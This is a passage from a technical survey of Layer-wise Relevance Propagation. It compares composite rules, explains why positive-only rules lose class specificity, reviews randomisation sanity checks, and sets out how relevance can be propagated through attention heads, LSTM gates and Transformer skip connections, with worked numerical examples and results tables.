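On CaffeNet, every composite scores far better than any rule used alone. With α = 1 in the convolutions, switching the fully connected layers to LRP-0 raises μ_w from 1.49 to 2.66. Separating the classes should help most on Pascal VOC, where pictures often show several of them.

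On VGG-16, composites do not outperform the other methods as clearly and consistently as Kohlbrenner and colleagues claim. By μ_w, the composites with α = 1 only match a single rule with α = 2 in all layers. By the unweighted μ, that single rule beats three of the four composites. Their conclusion that using a composite matters more than tuning its parameters holds on CaffeNet but not on VGG-16, where changing α from 1 to 2 within a composite improves μ_w about as much as replacing the single α = 2 rule with an α = 2 composite.

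Both measures ignore negative relevance, so they cannot show whether a composite correctly identifies evidence against a class. They also do not show which part of an object matters, since relevance anywhere in the box counts equally.

Researchers have since applied the composites to data other than photographs. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) tests explanation methods on convolutional networks for geoscience, including the composite with the αβ-rule, both with and without a flat rule in the lowest layers.

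### Searching for the best setting

The best setting in the table depends on the network and the measure. On CaffeNet, α = 2 with the flat rule in the first layer scores best on μ_w, but α = 1 without the flat rule scores best on μ. Adding the flat rule helps both networks when α is 2, but has no effect or does slight harm when α is 1.

Network depth doesn't explain which value of α works better, either. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* reports that α = 2 worked well on CaffeNet, while α = 1 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. In Kohlbrenner and colleagues' composites without a flat layer, the opposite held, with α = 1 ahead on CaffeNet and α = 2 ahead on the deeper VGG-16.

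One response is to search for the setting that suits a given network. Pahde and colleagues show how to do this with their evaluation framework, which scores candidate settings on a chosen aspect of explanation quality. Some of their measures conflict, so such a search cannot find a setting that is best in general. Optimising for concise heatmaps may well lead to different rules than optimising for faithfulness.

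*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2026) reports perturbation tests on ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2-S and a vision Transformer, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. In these tests, faithfulness deteriorates when β is too high or γ too low. Both settings let through large amounts of negative relevance, so the result fits the view that too little damping leaves the explanation noisy. The paper also shows example heatmaps from an "autotuned" version of the γ-rule.

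Binder and colleagues choose β automatically, for each neuron separately. Let P be the sum of a neuron's positive contributions and N the absolute sum of its negative ones. They want negative and positive relevance to have the same ratio as the contributions:

β / (1 + β) = N / P, so β = N / (P − N)

and they cap β at 3. (Their printed solution has P + N in the denominator, but then β would stay below 1/2 for any active neuron without a bias and the cap would do nothing.) The first example neuron, with contributions 2, 1 and −2, gets β = 2 and α = 3, which gives the inputs 2, 1 and −2 units. That is exactly LRP-0. Without a bias, P − N is the neuron's sum, so the adaptive rule always reduces to LRP-0 until N exceeds three quarters of P. Beyond that point the cap limits the inputs to 4 positive and 3 negative units for every unit of relevance. The rule is therefore a way of stabilising LRP-0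 without absorbing relevance.

*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* tries to avoid choosing a rule for each layer by using one that has no parameters to tune and never divides by values close to zero. The paper reports heatmaps that focus more closely on the object, and better accuracy than earlier LRP methods when only a small percentage of the most relevant pixels is considered. A rule without parameters is still a choice about how to divide relevance, so it needs the same testing on other networks as a tuned composite.

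### Why positive-only rules lose the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a mathematical reason for the αβ-rule's weak response to the class. Write the z⁺-rule's fractions for layer l as a matrix Z_l, with one column for each neuron above and one row for each neuron below. The relevance of the inputs is then

R = Z₁ Z₂ … Z_n v

where v is the relevance at the output. All entries are non-negative, and each column adds up to one. The z⁺ explanation of a neuron is therefore a weighted average of the explanations of the neurons below it. Averages are more alike than the things they average, and each layer averages again. The output classes are neurons too, so their explanations also grow alike.

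For example, suppose every layer has two neurons. The first sends 70% of its relevance to the first neuron in the layer below and 30% to the second. The second sends them 40% and 60%, respectively. The table shows the share of relevance on the first neuron after different numbers of layers, for each class the explanation can start from.

| Layers passed | Starting from class A | Starting from class B |
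|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.610 | 0.520 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.556 |
| 5 | 0.572 | 0.570 |

Each layer shrinks the gap to 30% of its previous size. In the limit, the product of the matrices has rank one, so it can be written as c dᵀ for two vectors c and d. Multiplying it by any vector v gives c · (dᵀv), so v can change the size of the explanation but not its pattern.

Sixt and colleagues prove this for an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit, provided the limit has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the theorem does not determine how far their explanations converge. Convolutions slow the convergence. A 1×1 convolution mixes channels but not positions, so its explanations converge only within each position, and larger filters mix positions gradually.

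They therefore measured the convergence on a small CIFAR-10 network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 images. In the most direct test, they replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors and propagated both down. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when the patterns are identical. For α = 1, β = 0, the median was above 0.999999 even in the small six-layer network. LRP-0 did not converge.

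Another test used SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images, to compare the explanation of the correct class with that of a random class. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. On one picture, VGG-16's normalised heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical under α = 1, β = 0.

The averaging argument fails when some fractions are negative, but the rule can still converge. In Sixt and colleagues' experiments, the αβ-rule converged with α = 2 and β = 1, and converged considerably on ResNet-50 with α = 5. It stopped converging at sufficiently large values, but the heatmaps became rather noisy. They did not test the γ-rule, so their results do not establish how a composite like Montavon's behaves.

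The only other modified backpropagation method that did not converge was DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference input. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but negative weights let one influence the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT also converged.

They also tested composites. On VGG-16, LRP-0 in the fully connected layers preserved differences between starting vectors, and the convergence began only in the convolutions. The fully connected layers could therefore strengthen some regions of the heatmap and weaken others, but the details within a region stayed the same. This is compatible with Kohlbrenner and colleagues' scores, which use bounding boxes and so measure only whether relevance is in the right region. On ResNet-50, the composites did not solve the problem. The network averages over all positions before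 its single fully connected layer, so each position starts with the same gradient vector. The last convolutions also work on a grid of only 7×7 positions, which a few 3×3 filters mix thoroughly.

According to Sixt and colleagues, contrastive LRP does not remove the underlying convergence either. It produces one heatmap for the chosen class and another for all the other classes, normalises both and subtracts the second from the first. The result looks more specific to the chosen class, even though the convergence remains.

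They offer several reasons why few people noticed. ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and the common digit dataset have one labelled object per picture, so a heatmap that marks it looks right for any class. People can also easily blame a strange heatmap on the network. The problem may do little harm in some applications, such as brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local features are predictive and there is little conflicting evidence.

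### Randomising the network's parameters

If an explanation describes a trained network, replacing the network's weights with random ones should change the explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested this by randomising the layers one after another, starting at the output, and comparing each new heatmap with the original. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative gradients at each ReLU, failed this test.

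Sixt and colleagues ran the test on many more methods. For the methods that converge, including the z⁺-rule, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after they randomised some of the convolutional layers. They also compared inverted heatmaps, because randomising the last layer sometimes only flipped the sign of the whole explanation.

Binder and colleagues object to using the randomisation test to rank methods. They compared it with a perturbation test on 1,000 ImageNet images, in which they replaced the 30 most relevant regions with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly outperformed the gradient, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients (a method that averages gradients along a path from a reference input) in the perturbation test. The gradient-based methods did better in the randomisation test.

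Part of the discrepancy comes from SSIM. For two patches A and B it is

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where the μs are means, σ_A² and σ_B² are variances, σ_AB is the covariance and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Two patches of independent noise have zero covariance, which makes the second factor small. A heatmap of random numbers, drawn afresh each time, would therefore do extremely well in the randomisation test, although it contains no information about the network. Noisy gradients get some of the same advantage.

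Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful explanation should keep some of its structure when a network's upper layers are randomised. If the unchanged lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, randomising the upper layers cannot make the network respond to it, so its relevance should stay low. They randomised VGG-16 above layer 12 and found that an LRP composite still assigned little relevance to a lake surface and grass, while the outlines of faces and hats remained visible.

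Large activations tend to persist as well. Binder and colleagues consider a randomised neuron that receives two groups of inputs, one with values at least K times as large as the other's. By their formula, if the groups have equal numbers of inputs and K = 10, the group with smaller values has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. The argument is weaker when small activations are far more numerous, since the same formula gives 25% when there are 100 of them for each large one.

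Skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution near the end of a ResNet-34, the new class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones. The relevance that passed through the convolution changed a lot, but most of the relevance went through the skip connection and stayed the same. The network had not changed much, so a completely different explanation would have misrepresented it.

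These arguments explain why a good method may score well above zero on similarity, but not why the heatmaps for two different classes should be nearly identical. The cosine test also needs neither SSIM nor a randomised network. The perturbation test is not strong evidence against Sixt and colleagues either, because Guided Backpropagation does well on it despite ignoring the last layer. This is probably because ImageNet photographs usually have one main object, and blurring that object lowers the score whether or not the heatmap depends on the class.

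The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the parameters should change the explanation, and recommend using the test only to detect whether it does. They suggest two refinements: measuring change only for inputs that the network responds to, and leaving out relevance that passes through skip connections. They admit that both are hard to define for networks in general. The sign of the relevance also matters, since Integrated Gradients failed the original test on absolute values but passed it on signed values in later work that Binder and colleagues cite.

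*Local Additive Feature Attribution* still lists failure in such tests as the typical risk of methods that modify backpropagation. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes reading their heatmaps as a picture of the input information that the network uses for its decision, instead of a score for each input. On that reading, a z⁺ heatmap could still show what information the network uses from a photograph, but it would not divide the score for "castle" among the pixels.

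## Why attention does not fit the linear-layer rules

The rules for linear layers assume that the weights are fixed after training. Attention, the operation that moves information between the tokens of a Transformer, also forms weighted sums, but it computes the weights from the tokens. Anyone designing a propagation rule for attention therefore has to decide whether a token receives relevance only for the content that the weights multiply, or also for its effect on the weights.

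### Inside an attention head

An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. The head then takes the dot product of token j's query with the key of every token i. The scaled result is called a logit:

s_ij = q_j · k_i / √d

where d is the number of features in a key. A softmax turns the logits for one query into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

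p_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_mj)

The head's output for token j is the average of all the values under these weights:

y_j = Σ_i p_ij v_i

In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. Translation models also use cross-attention, where the queries come from the translation so far and the keys and values from the source sentence. An attention layer runs several heads in parallel, joins their outputs and passes them through another linear layer.

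Each token thus influences the result both through its value, which is the content the head moves, and through its key and query, which help determine what content is moved. In the phrase "not good", the key of "not" may give it a large weight in the output for "good", and its value may then add the negation to that output.

The following head has one query and two tokens. All vectors have a single feature, and the query is 1.

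| Token | Key | Logit | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ln 3 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −2 | −0.5 |

The exponentials of the logits are 3 and 1, so the attention weights are 3/4 and 1/4. The output and its relevance are both 1. Token 2 lowers the output despite its positive attention weight. Anyone who reads attention weights as an explanation, a common practice that Chefer and colleagues call myopic, would miss this.

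### Operations without an obvious rule

| Operation | In the example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights times values | 0.75 · 2 + 0.25 · (−2) = 1 | Both factors depend on the input |
| Softmax | (ln 3, 0) becomes (0.75, 0.25) | Every weight depends on every logit, and zero logits still give positive weights |
| Query times keys | 1 · ln 3 and 1 · 0 | Both factors depend on the input |

If the attention weights are held fixed, the weighted sum is a linear layer, and LRP-0 gives the two values relevances of 1.5 and −0.5. If the values are held fixed instead, the sum is linear in the attention weights, which also get 1.5 and −0.5. Applying the rule to both factors turns one unit of relevance into two. Achtibat and colleagues prove that this doubling occurs in every such matrix product, under both the z⁺-rule and the ε-rule (apart from the small amount that ε absorbs). The product of queries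 and keys has the same problem.

The softmax is harder to handle. The identity rule was meant for functions with one input and one output, but in a softmax, raising one logit lowers all the other weights. The softmax also has a non-zero output at zero, because N logits of zero give N weights of 1/N. Achtibat and colleagues compare this non-zero output to a hidden bias term.

The size of a logit also means little by itself. Adding 10 to both logits in the example leaves the weights at 0.75 and 0.25, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Most LRP rules measure an input's contribution by its size, so they can treat the original and shifted logits very differently.

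### The covariance term

Gradient×Input needs no special rule for any of these operations, so it shows what happens to relevance without one. Ali and colleagues calculated how much relevance Gradient×Input creates or destroys in an attention head. They treat the value matrix as a separate linear layer, so their head averages the input vectors x_i directly. They write x'_j for the token that supplies the query.

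A scaling argument like the one for LayerNorm leads to their result. Suppose all the x_i grow by the same factor t. The content grows by t, which at t = 1 changes the output at the rate y_j. The logits grow by t as well, and the attention weights respond at the rate

dp_ij/dt = p_ij (s_ij − E_j[s])

Here E_j is the average over tokens with the attention weights as probabilities. Multiplying each rate by x_i and summing gives Cov_j(s, x), the covariance between logits and inputs under the same probabilities. Scaling the query token x'_j changes only the logits, so it adds the same covariance again. The total relevance, which is Proposition 3.1 in Ali and colleagues' paper, is therefore

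Σ_i R(x_i) + Σ_j R(x'_j) = Σ_j R(y_j) + 2 Σ_j Cov_j(s, x)ᵀ ∂f/∂y_j

The last term is positive if the tokens with high logits also tend to carry content that raises the score. Ali and colleagues consider some covariance likely, since the logits depend on the inputs. As a result, Gradient×Input can give some heads too much weight in the explanation and others too little.

In the numerical head, the covariance between logits and values is 0.75 · ln 3 ≈ 0.824. The table shows how much relevance takes each route.

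| Route | Token 1 | Token 2 | Query token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the values | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Through the keys | 0.824 | 0 | 0 | 0.824 |
| Through the query | 0 | 0 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| All routes | 2.324 | −0.5 | 0.824 | 2.648 |

One unit of relevance has become 2.65. Relevance can also be lost. If the values were 3 and 5, the output would be 3.5 but the inputs would receive 2.68 units, because the token with the higher logit now has the lower value. The covariance is zero when all logits are equal and small when one token has nearly all the weight. With the original values and attention weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the excess is 19% of the output, compared with 165% in the example.

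Ali and colleagues state the proposition under the assumption that the logits and the inputs both average zero under every attention distribution. This would make the head's output always zero, since the output is the average of the inputs under the attention weights. The result holds without the assumption. Their appendix gives a general equation with two extra terms, E_j[(s − E_j[s]) x] and E_j[s (x − E_j[x])], and multiplying out shows that each equals the covariance. The head in the numerical example is not centred either, and the formula still gives the right total. The result does require the logits to grow in proportion to the inputs, which fails if the query and key layers have biases.

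### The first applications to translation

Researchers applied LRP to attention before anyone had analysed these problems. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017) used it on a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and uses attention to choose among the source words. They measured how much each source word and each word already translated contributed to the network's hidden states. They used LRP-0 for matrix products and ignored nonlinear functions. They don't discuss the softmax separately, so Achtibat and colleagues assume that Ding and colleagues used the identity rule for it.

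For element-wise products, Ding and colleagues divided relevance in proportion to the factors, so that u₁ gets the share u₁ / (u₁ + u₂). This conserves relevance, but a factor's value is a poor measure of what it contributes to a product. For 0.25 · (−2), the rule gives −14% of the relevance to the first factor and 114% to the second. For 0.5 · (−0.5), it divides by zero.

Ding and colleagues' evidence consists of case studies from a Chinese–English system. In one, the system failed to translate the source word for "house" in a phrase about the senate and house, and ended the sentence too early. The attention weights pointed to the missing word, but the relevance was higher for the end-of-sentence marker. In another, the system repeated the word "history" several times, and the preceding English word "the" had high relevance. They conclude that attention weights alone are not enough to analyse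 such errors. The cases make this plausible, but they do not test whether the relevance values are correct.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, applied these rules to a Transformer with six encoder layers of eight heads each. They wanted the relevance of whole heads, so they stopped the backward pass at the encoder layer under study rather than continuing to the input tokens. They summed relevance over each head's output neurons, normalised it within the layer, and averaged it over a development set.

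In each layer, a few heads had much more relevance than the rest. Many of these put most of their weight on an adjacent word or on a word in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb's subject. The most relevant head in the first layer usually pointed to the rarest words in the sentence.

To check which heads mattered, Voita and colleagues trained the model to switch off as many heads as possible. On English–Russian translation, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. The heads with recognisable functions were among the last to be removed. Because pruning doesn't use LRP, this result supports the relevance ranking, but only in broad terms. A ranking of heads can also be right when the amounts of relevance are wrong enough to ruin an explanation of single words.

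### A Taylor expansion of the softmax

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, next propagated relevance all the way to the tokens. They wanted to measure how much of each prediction came from the source sentence and how much from the translation so far. They chose LRP because it conserves relevance, so the two contributions add up to the whole prediction.

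For the softmax, they adapted the approach that Binder and colleagues had used for local renormalisation. With n logits s_i, reference point ŝ and f standing for one of the attention weights, the contribution of logit i is

z_i = f(ŝ)/n + (∂f/∂s_i)(s) · (s_i − ŝ_i)

The gradient is evaluated at the actual input, the reference point ŝ is the zero vector, and the logits share the constant term f(ŝ) equally. In the numerical head, f(0) is 0.5 for either attention weight, so each logit gets 0.25 from the constant term. For the first attention weight, the gradient term adds 0.206 to logit 1's contribution and nothing to logit 2's. The contributions are then 0.456 and 0.25, so logit 1 gets 65% of this weight's relevance and logit 2 gets 35%, even though logit 2 is zero.

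They divided relevance in proportion to positive contributions only (α = 1, β = 0) throughout the model, including the softmax. This makes all relevances positive, so they can be read as percentages. They had also tried counting negative contributions equally, but when they inspected the heatmaps by eye, the patterns did not look reasonable.

On English–French translation, the source's share of relevance fell as the translation grew longer, with a large drop at the end-of-sentence marker. Models trained on more data relied more on the source and concentrated their relevance on fewer tokens. When the researchers replaced the translation so far with the start of an unrelated sentence, even a single word, the source's share dropped sharply. This fits earlier reports that translation models can stop using the source and produce fluent text unrelated to it.

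The percentages depend on how much relevance the rule sends through the attention weights to the query. In cross-attention, the values come from the source and the query comes from the translation so far, so this relevance moves from the source's share to the translation's share. Achtibat and colleagues add that the positive-only rule doubles relevance when applied to both factors of the product of weights and values. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute percentages, because the same rule applies to all of them.

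### Relevance for both factors

Chefer and colleagues were the first in this line of work to address the doubling directly. They compute relevance for both factors of a matrix product, u and v, and show that the total is not conserved in general. Then they rescale both. For u, the formula is

R̄_u = R_u · |ΣR_u| / (|ΣR_u| + |ΣR_v|) · ΣR / ΣR_u

where ΣR is the relevance that arrived from above, and the formula for v is analogous. In the numerical head, the weights and the values each have relevances of 1.5 and −0.5 before rescaling, and 0.75 and −0.25 afterwards. Because both factors of a matrix product always start with the same total, the rescaling amounts to dividing by two. AttnLRP later reached the same division from a different argument.

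The rescaling has a stronger effect at skip connections. In the earlier example of two branches that nearly cancel, it changes the shares from about 22,026 and −22,025 to about 0.5 each. This shrinks the large numbers, but it also reverses the sign of every relevance value in a branch whose total was negative.

To compute the final scores, Chefer and colleagues multiply the relevance of each attention weight in a block by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, set negative products to zero and average over the heads. They then add the identity matrix to account for the skip connection. Finally, they multiply the matrices of all blocks together and take the row for the classification token, whose vector the classifier uses for its prediction.

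This combination loses the sign of the evidence. In the numerical head, the gradients with respect to the attention weights are the values, 2 and −2. Multiplying them by the relevances 0.75 and −0.25 gives 1.5 and 0.5, so token 2 gets a positive score even though it lowers the output. The scores also no longer add up to the class score. Achtibat and colleagues describe them as roughly a mean squared relevance.

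Chefer and colleagues tested the method on a vision Transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens. The perturbation scores below are areas, in percent, under the curve of accuracy as pixels are removed from ImageNet validation images. Pixel accuracy measures agreement with hand-drawn object outlines. Rollout is an older method that multiplies the attention matrices of all blocks without gradients or relevance.

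| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights of the last block | 23.99 | 45.55 | 67.84 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 73.54 |
| LRP down to the pixels | 41.94 | 43.49 | 51.09 |
| LRP stopped at the last block | 19.64 | 50.49 | 76.31 |
| Chefer et al., last block only | 18.01 | 52.43 | 78.32 |
| Chefer et al., without gradients | 18.23 | 52.88 | 77.66 |
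| Chefer et al., complete | 17.03 | 54.16 | 79.70 |

Standard LRP did far worse when it propagated relevance to the pixels than when it stopped at the last block. Something clearly goes wrong below that block, but attention may not be the only cause. The LRP baseline used a z⁺-rule that was designed for ReLU networks and is poorly suited to this model's GELUs.

The complete method did best on all three measures. Its explanations also depended on the class. Explaining the true class instead of the predicted one improved its score on the first measure to 16.04, while standard LRP's score stayed at 41.93. But the last block alone gave most of the advantage, and Chefer and colleagues attribute it mainly to combining relevance with attention gradients. The table is therefore weak evidence about whether their propagation rules are right. According to Achtibat and colleagues, Chefer's group later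 dropped the relevances, kept the gradients and found that this improved faithfulness in cross-attention.

### Relevance on a logit of zero

Achtibat and colleagues left the LRP variants of Voita, Sennrich and Titov and of Chefer and colleagues out of their main comparison because the variants were numerically unstable in preliminary experiments. They attribute the instability to enforcing conservation at the softmax, which can cause the same division by zero as spreading the error term in LayerNorm. An attention weight is positive even if its logit is zero, so assigning all its relevance to the logits can give relevance to a logit of zero.

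The second token of the numerical head is such a case. After the division by two, its attention weight has a relevance of −0.25, which the identity rule passes on to a logit of zero. In a real head, a logit is a sum over many features, so suppose this one is the sum of 1 and −1. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the ε-rule would turn −0.25 into messages of −250,000 and 250,000. Adding 10 to both logits would prevent such large messages without changing the output, so their size depends on a property of the logits that does not affect the prediction.

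Achtibat and colleagues showed the effect in a language model by explaining one LLaMa 2-7b answer about the 1922 Everest expedition. With the identity rule at the softmax, or with the constant term spread equally over the logits, relevances reached magnitudes of 10¹⁵ and the heatmaps looked like random noise. With CP-LRP or AttnLRP, the relevances stayed between −4 and 4.

This demonstration used AttnLRP's rules in all the other layers, so it doesn't fully reproduce the older methods. Voita, Sennrich and Titov divide by the sum of positive contributions, which would be 1 in the example above, so the relevance would not explode there. The claim that their variant was also unstable rests on the preliminary experiments, for which Achtibat and colleagues give no figures.

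Another way to force conservation is to leave out the constant term and divide by the sum of the gradient terms alone. This avoids giving relevance to a zero logit but can reverse signs. For the second attention weight, the only non-zero gradient term is −0.206, from logit 1. Dividing it by itself gives logit 1 the full relevance of −0.25. Raising logit 1 helps the output by shrinking the weight on the harmful second token, so the negative sign is wrong. The two newer variants avoid forcing all the relevance through the softmax. CP-LRP sends none through it, and AttnLRP lets a bias term absorb part of it.

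## Treating attention weights as constants

CP-LRP avoids the softmax by holding the attention weights at their forward-pass values. Each token therefore receives relevance for the content a head moved from it, but none for its influence on the attention weights. Ali and colleagues proposed this method together with the constant scale for LayerNorm.

### The AH-rule

With fixed weights, an attention head is a linear layer whose inputs are the vectors it averages. Applying LRP-0 to this layer gives the AH-rule (AH stands for attention head):

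R(x_i) = Σ_j [x_i p_ij / Σ_m x_m p_mj] R(y_j)

The value matrix is again a separate linear layer, so x_i can stand for the values. The rule applies to each feature separately, and a token's relevance is the sum over its features. The fractions for each output add up to one, so the head conserves relevance.

In the previous section's numerical example of an attention head, the two values receive relevance of 1.5 and −0.5, and the query and keys receive none. Without the routes through the query and keys, the total falls from 2.648 under Gradient×Input back to 1.

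In self-attention, a query token can still receive relevance through its own value and the skip connection. In a translation model's cross-attention, all the values come from the source sentence, so the AH-rule gives all the head's relevance to the source.

### Detaching the weights

Deep learning software computes gradients by recording how each number depends on earlier ones. PyTorch's "detach" function keeps a number's value but removes its history from this record. Detaching the attention weights makes the head linear in the values, so ordinary Gradient×Input gives the same result as the AH-rule.

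In their 2025 comparison of methods, Arras and colleagues prove this for any product in which one factor is detached. They also point out that the gradient version never divides by the output, so it doesn't need the stabiliser ε, which absorbs some relevance in an explicit implementation.

Detaching changes neither the prediction nor the trained weights. It also saves time, because the backward pass has fewer steps. On short film-review sentences, Ali and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds per explanation with attention weights and LayerNorm scales detached, compared with 0.017 seconds for plain Gradient×Input.

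### The precedent in LSTM gates

The same idea had already been used for LSTMs, recurrent networks that were the standard choice for text before Transformers. An LSTM stores information in memory cells and controls them with gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply a signal, so a gate of 0.1 lets a tenth of the signal through. Like attention weights, gates depend on the input.

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, gave all the relevance of the product of a gate and a signal to the signal and none to the gate. They argued that the gate already has its effect in the forward pass. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, so the product receives little relevance from the layer above to pass on to the signal. In an attention head, a small attention weight reduces a value's relevance in the same way.

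*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* calls this rule "signal-take-all" and derives it by deep Taylor decomposition. It models the relevance of the product as

R(z_g, z_s) = sigmoid(z_g) · tanh(z_s) · c

where z_g and z_s are the sums that feed the gate and the signal, and c is a constant. A sigmoid is never zero, so the product can only be zero where z_s is zero. The nearest reference point therefore leaves z_g unchanged, and the gate's term in the expansion, which multiplies the change in z_g, vanishes. (The signal's term matches the full relevance exactly only if the identity or a ReLU replaces the tanh.)

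Ali and colleagues cite this derivation as theoretical support for their own rule, but it only partly applies to attention. Attention weights are never zero either, so the derivation works for a single product of weight and value. But a head adds several such products, and their sum can reach zero without any change in the values. In the numerical example, equal weights make the sum zero, since 0.5 · 2 + 0.5 · (−2) = 0. Using that reference point would send the relevance to the logits instead of to the values.

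The experiments with LSTMs are better evidence. In one, 50 small networks, each with a single memory cell, learned to add two numbers in a longer sequence. A good explanation should assign relevance to each of the two numbers in proportion to its value, and none to the other positions. The table shows the results for several ways of dividing a product's relevance between gate and signal.

| Division of the product | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of relevance on the two numbers |
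|---|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.95% |
| Equal | 0.29 | 0.51 | 54% |
| In proportion to the factors | 0.01 | 0.10 | 18% |
| In proportion to absolute values | 0.07 | 0.12 | 18% |
| Gradient×Input | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.7% |

Signal-take-all also passed a harder test involving subtraction, which the other three divisions failed. On a trained sentiment classifier, removing the words it ranked highest lowered accuracy about as fast as removing words ranked by leave-one-out scores. The other three divisions did hardly better than a random order. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) likewise treats gates as weights specific to a time step, citing earlier evidence that LRP works poorly on LSTMs when gates take part in the propagation.

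The arithmetic test deliberately left out the hardest cases, which are inputs that indicate where the network should look. The original version included markers that showed which numbers to add. The experimenters removed them because nobody knows how much relevance a marker should get, so the test doesn't measure how well signal-take-all handles such inputs. The results also got worse when the LSTM had more memory cells. The paper suggests this may be because such networks also use gates to store the numbers.

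A word's relevance can still depend on its context when the gates are treated as constants. In the 2017 paper's explanations of the class "very negative", "n't" had negative relevance before "waste" and positive relevance before "funny". An LSTM's signals, like its gates, depend on earlier words, so some interaction between words remains when the gates are fixed.

### Tests on reviews, tweets, molecules and digits

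Ali and colleagues first checked conservation on a sentiment classifier and a digit classifier. With both of their rules, the summed relevance of the inputs closely followed the output score. They attribute the remaining deviations to biases. Gradient×Input failed this check, as did three attention-based methods tested on the sentiment classifier. Since the two rules conserve relevance by construction, the check mostly confirms that nothing else in the network breaks conservation.

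They then ran perturbation tests on nine datasets: seven of text, one of molecules (BACE), and one of handwritten digits cut into patches. They used a Graphormer, a Transformer for graphs, for the molecules and digits, so the study includes no ordinary image Transformer.

The first test starts with an empty input, adds the most relevant tokens or graph nodes first, and measures the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. A larger area is better. The table shows what each rule adds to Gradient×Input.

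| Dataset | Gradient×Input | AH-rule only | LN-rule only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| SST-2 film-review sentences | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Tweets, emotion | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Tweets, hate speech | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
| Tweets, sentiment | 0.651 | 0.668 | 0.710 | 0.713 |
| MELD dialogue | 0.591 | 0.594 | 0.632 | 0.635 |
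| Semaine dialogue | 0.529 | 0.544 | 0.593 | 0.606 |
| BACE molecules | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |
| Digits | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| Mean | 0.728 | 0.737 | 0.777 | 0.783 |

Using the AH-rule and the LN-rule together gave the best score on every dataset, but most of the gain came from the LN-rule, which handles LayerNorm. On average, the AH-rule added 0.009 to the score of Gradient×Input and 0.006 to that of the LN-rule. The AH-rule alone scored slightly below Gradient×Input on film reviews and molecules.

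The second test removes inputs in the opposite order, starting with those of the smallest absolute relevance, and measures the squared change in the model's outputs, where lower is better. Both rules together again did best on every dataset. On SST-2, the AH-rule helped more than in the first test, and adding it to the LN-rule lowered the error from 1.78 to 1.56. On its own, the AH-rule was worse than Gradient×Input on three datasets (molecules, tweet sentiment and MELD).

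These results support CP-LRP as a whole. They are weaker evidence for treating attention weights as constants, because the ablation compared this only with the full gradient, which does not conserve relevance. Most of the text tasks also concern sentiment or emotion, where a few strong words often determine the answer. A task that requires the model to locate the relevant part of a text would be a harder test for a rule that ignores how a head selects tokens.

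Ali and colleagues also applied the method to DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews, to look for gender bias. They ranked the names in the reviews by their relevance to the difference between the positive and negative outputs. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed the prediction most strongly towards positive, while "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan" were among the names that pushed it furthest towards negative. Because the method treats attention weights as constants, this ranking leaves out any effect a name had by redirecting attention to other words.

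### ALTI-Logit

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, make the same assumption in a method that needs no backward pass. ALTI-Logit starts from the skip connections of a language model. Because every block adds its output to what came before, the final vector at the last position is a sum of the initial token vector x⁰, the attention outputs a^l and the feed-forward outputs m^l of all layers l. The score of a candidate next word w is the dot product of this sum with a learned vector u_w, so it splits as well:

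score(w) = x⁰ · u_w + Σ_l a^l · u_w + Σ_l m^l · u_w

If we treat the attention weights and the normalisation scale as constants, each attention output is a sum of one term per token, plus a bias. The dot product of a token's term with u_w is the amount that the token's vector added to the score in this layer.

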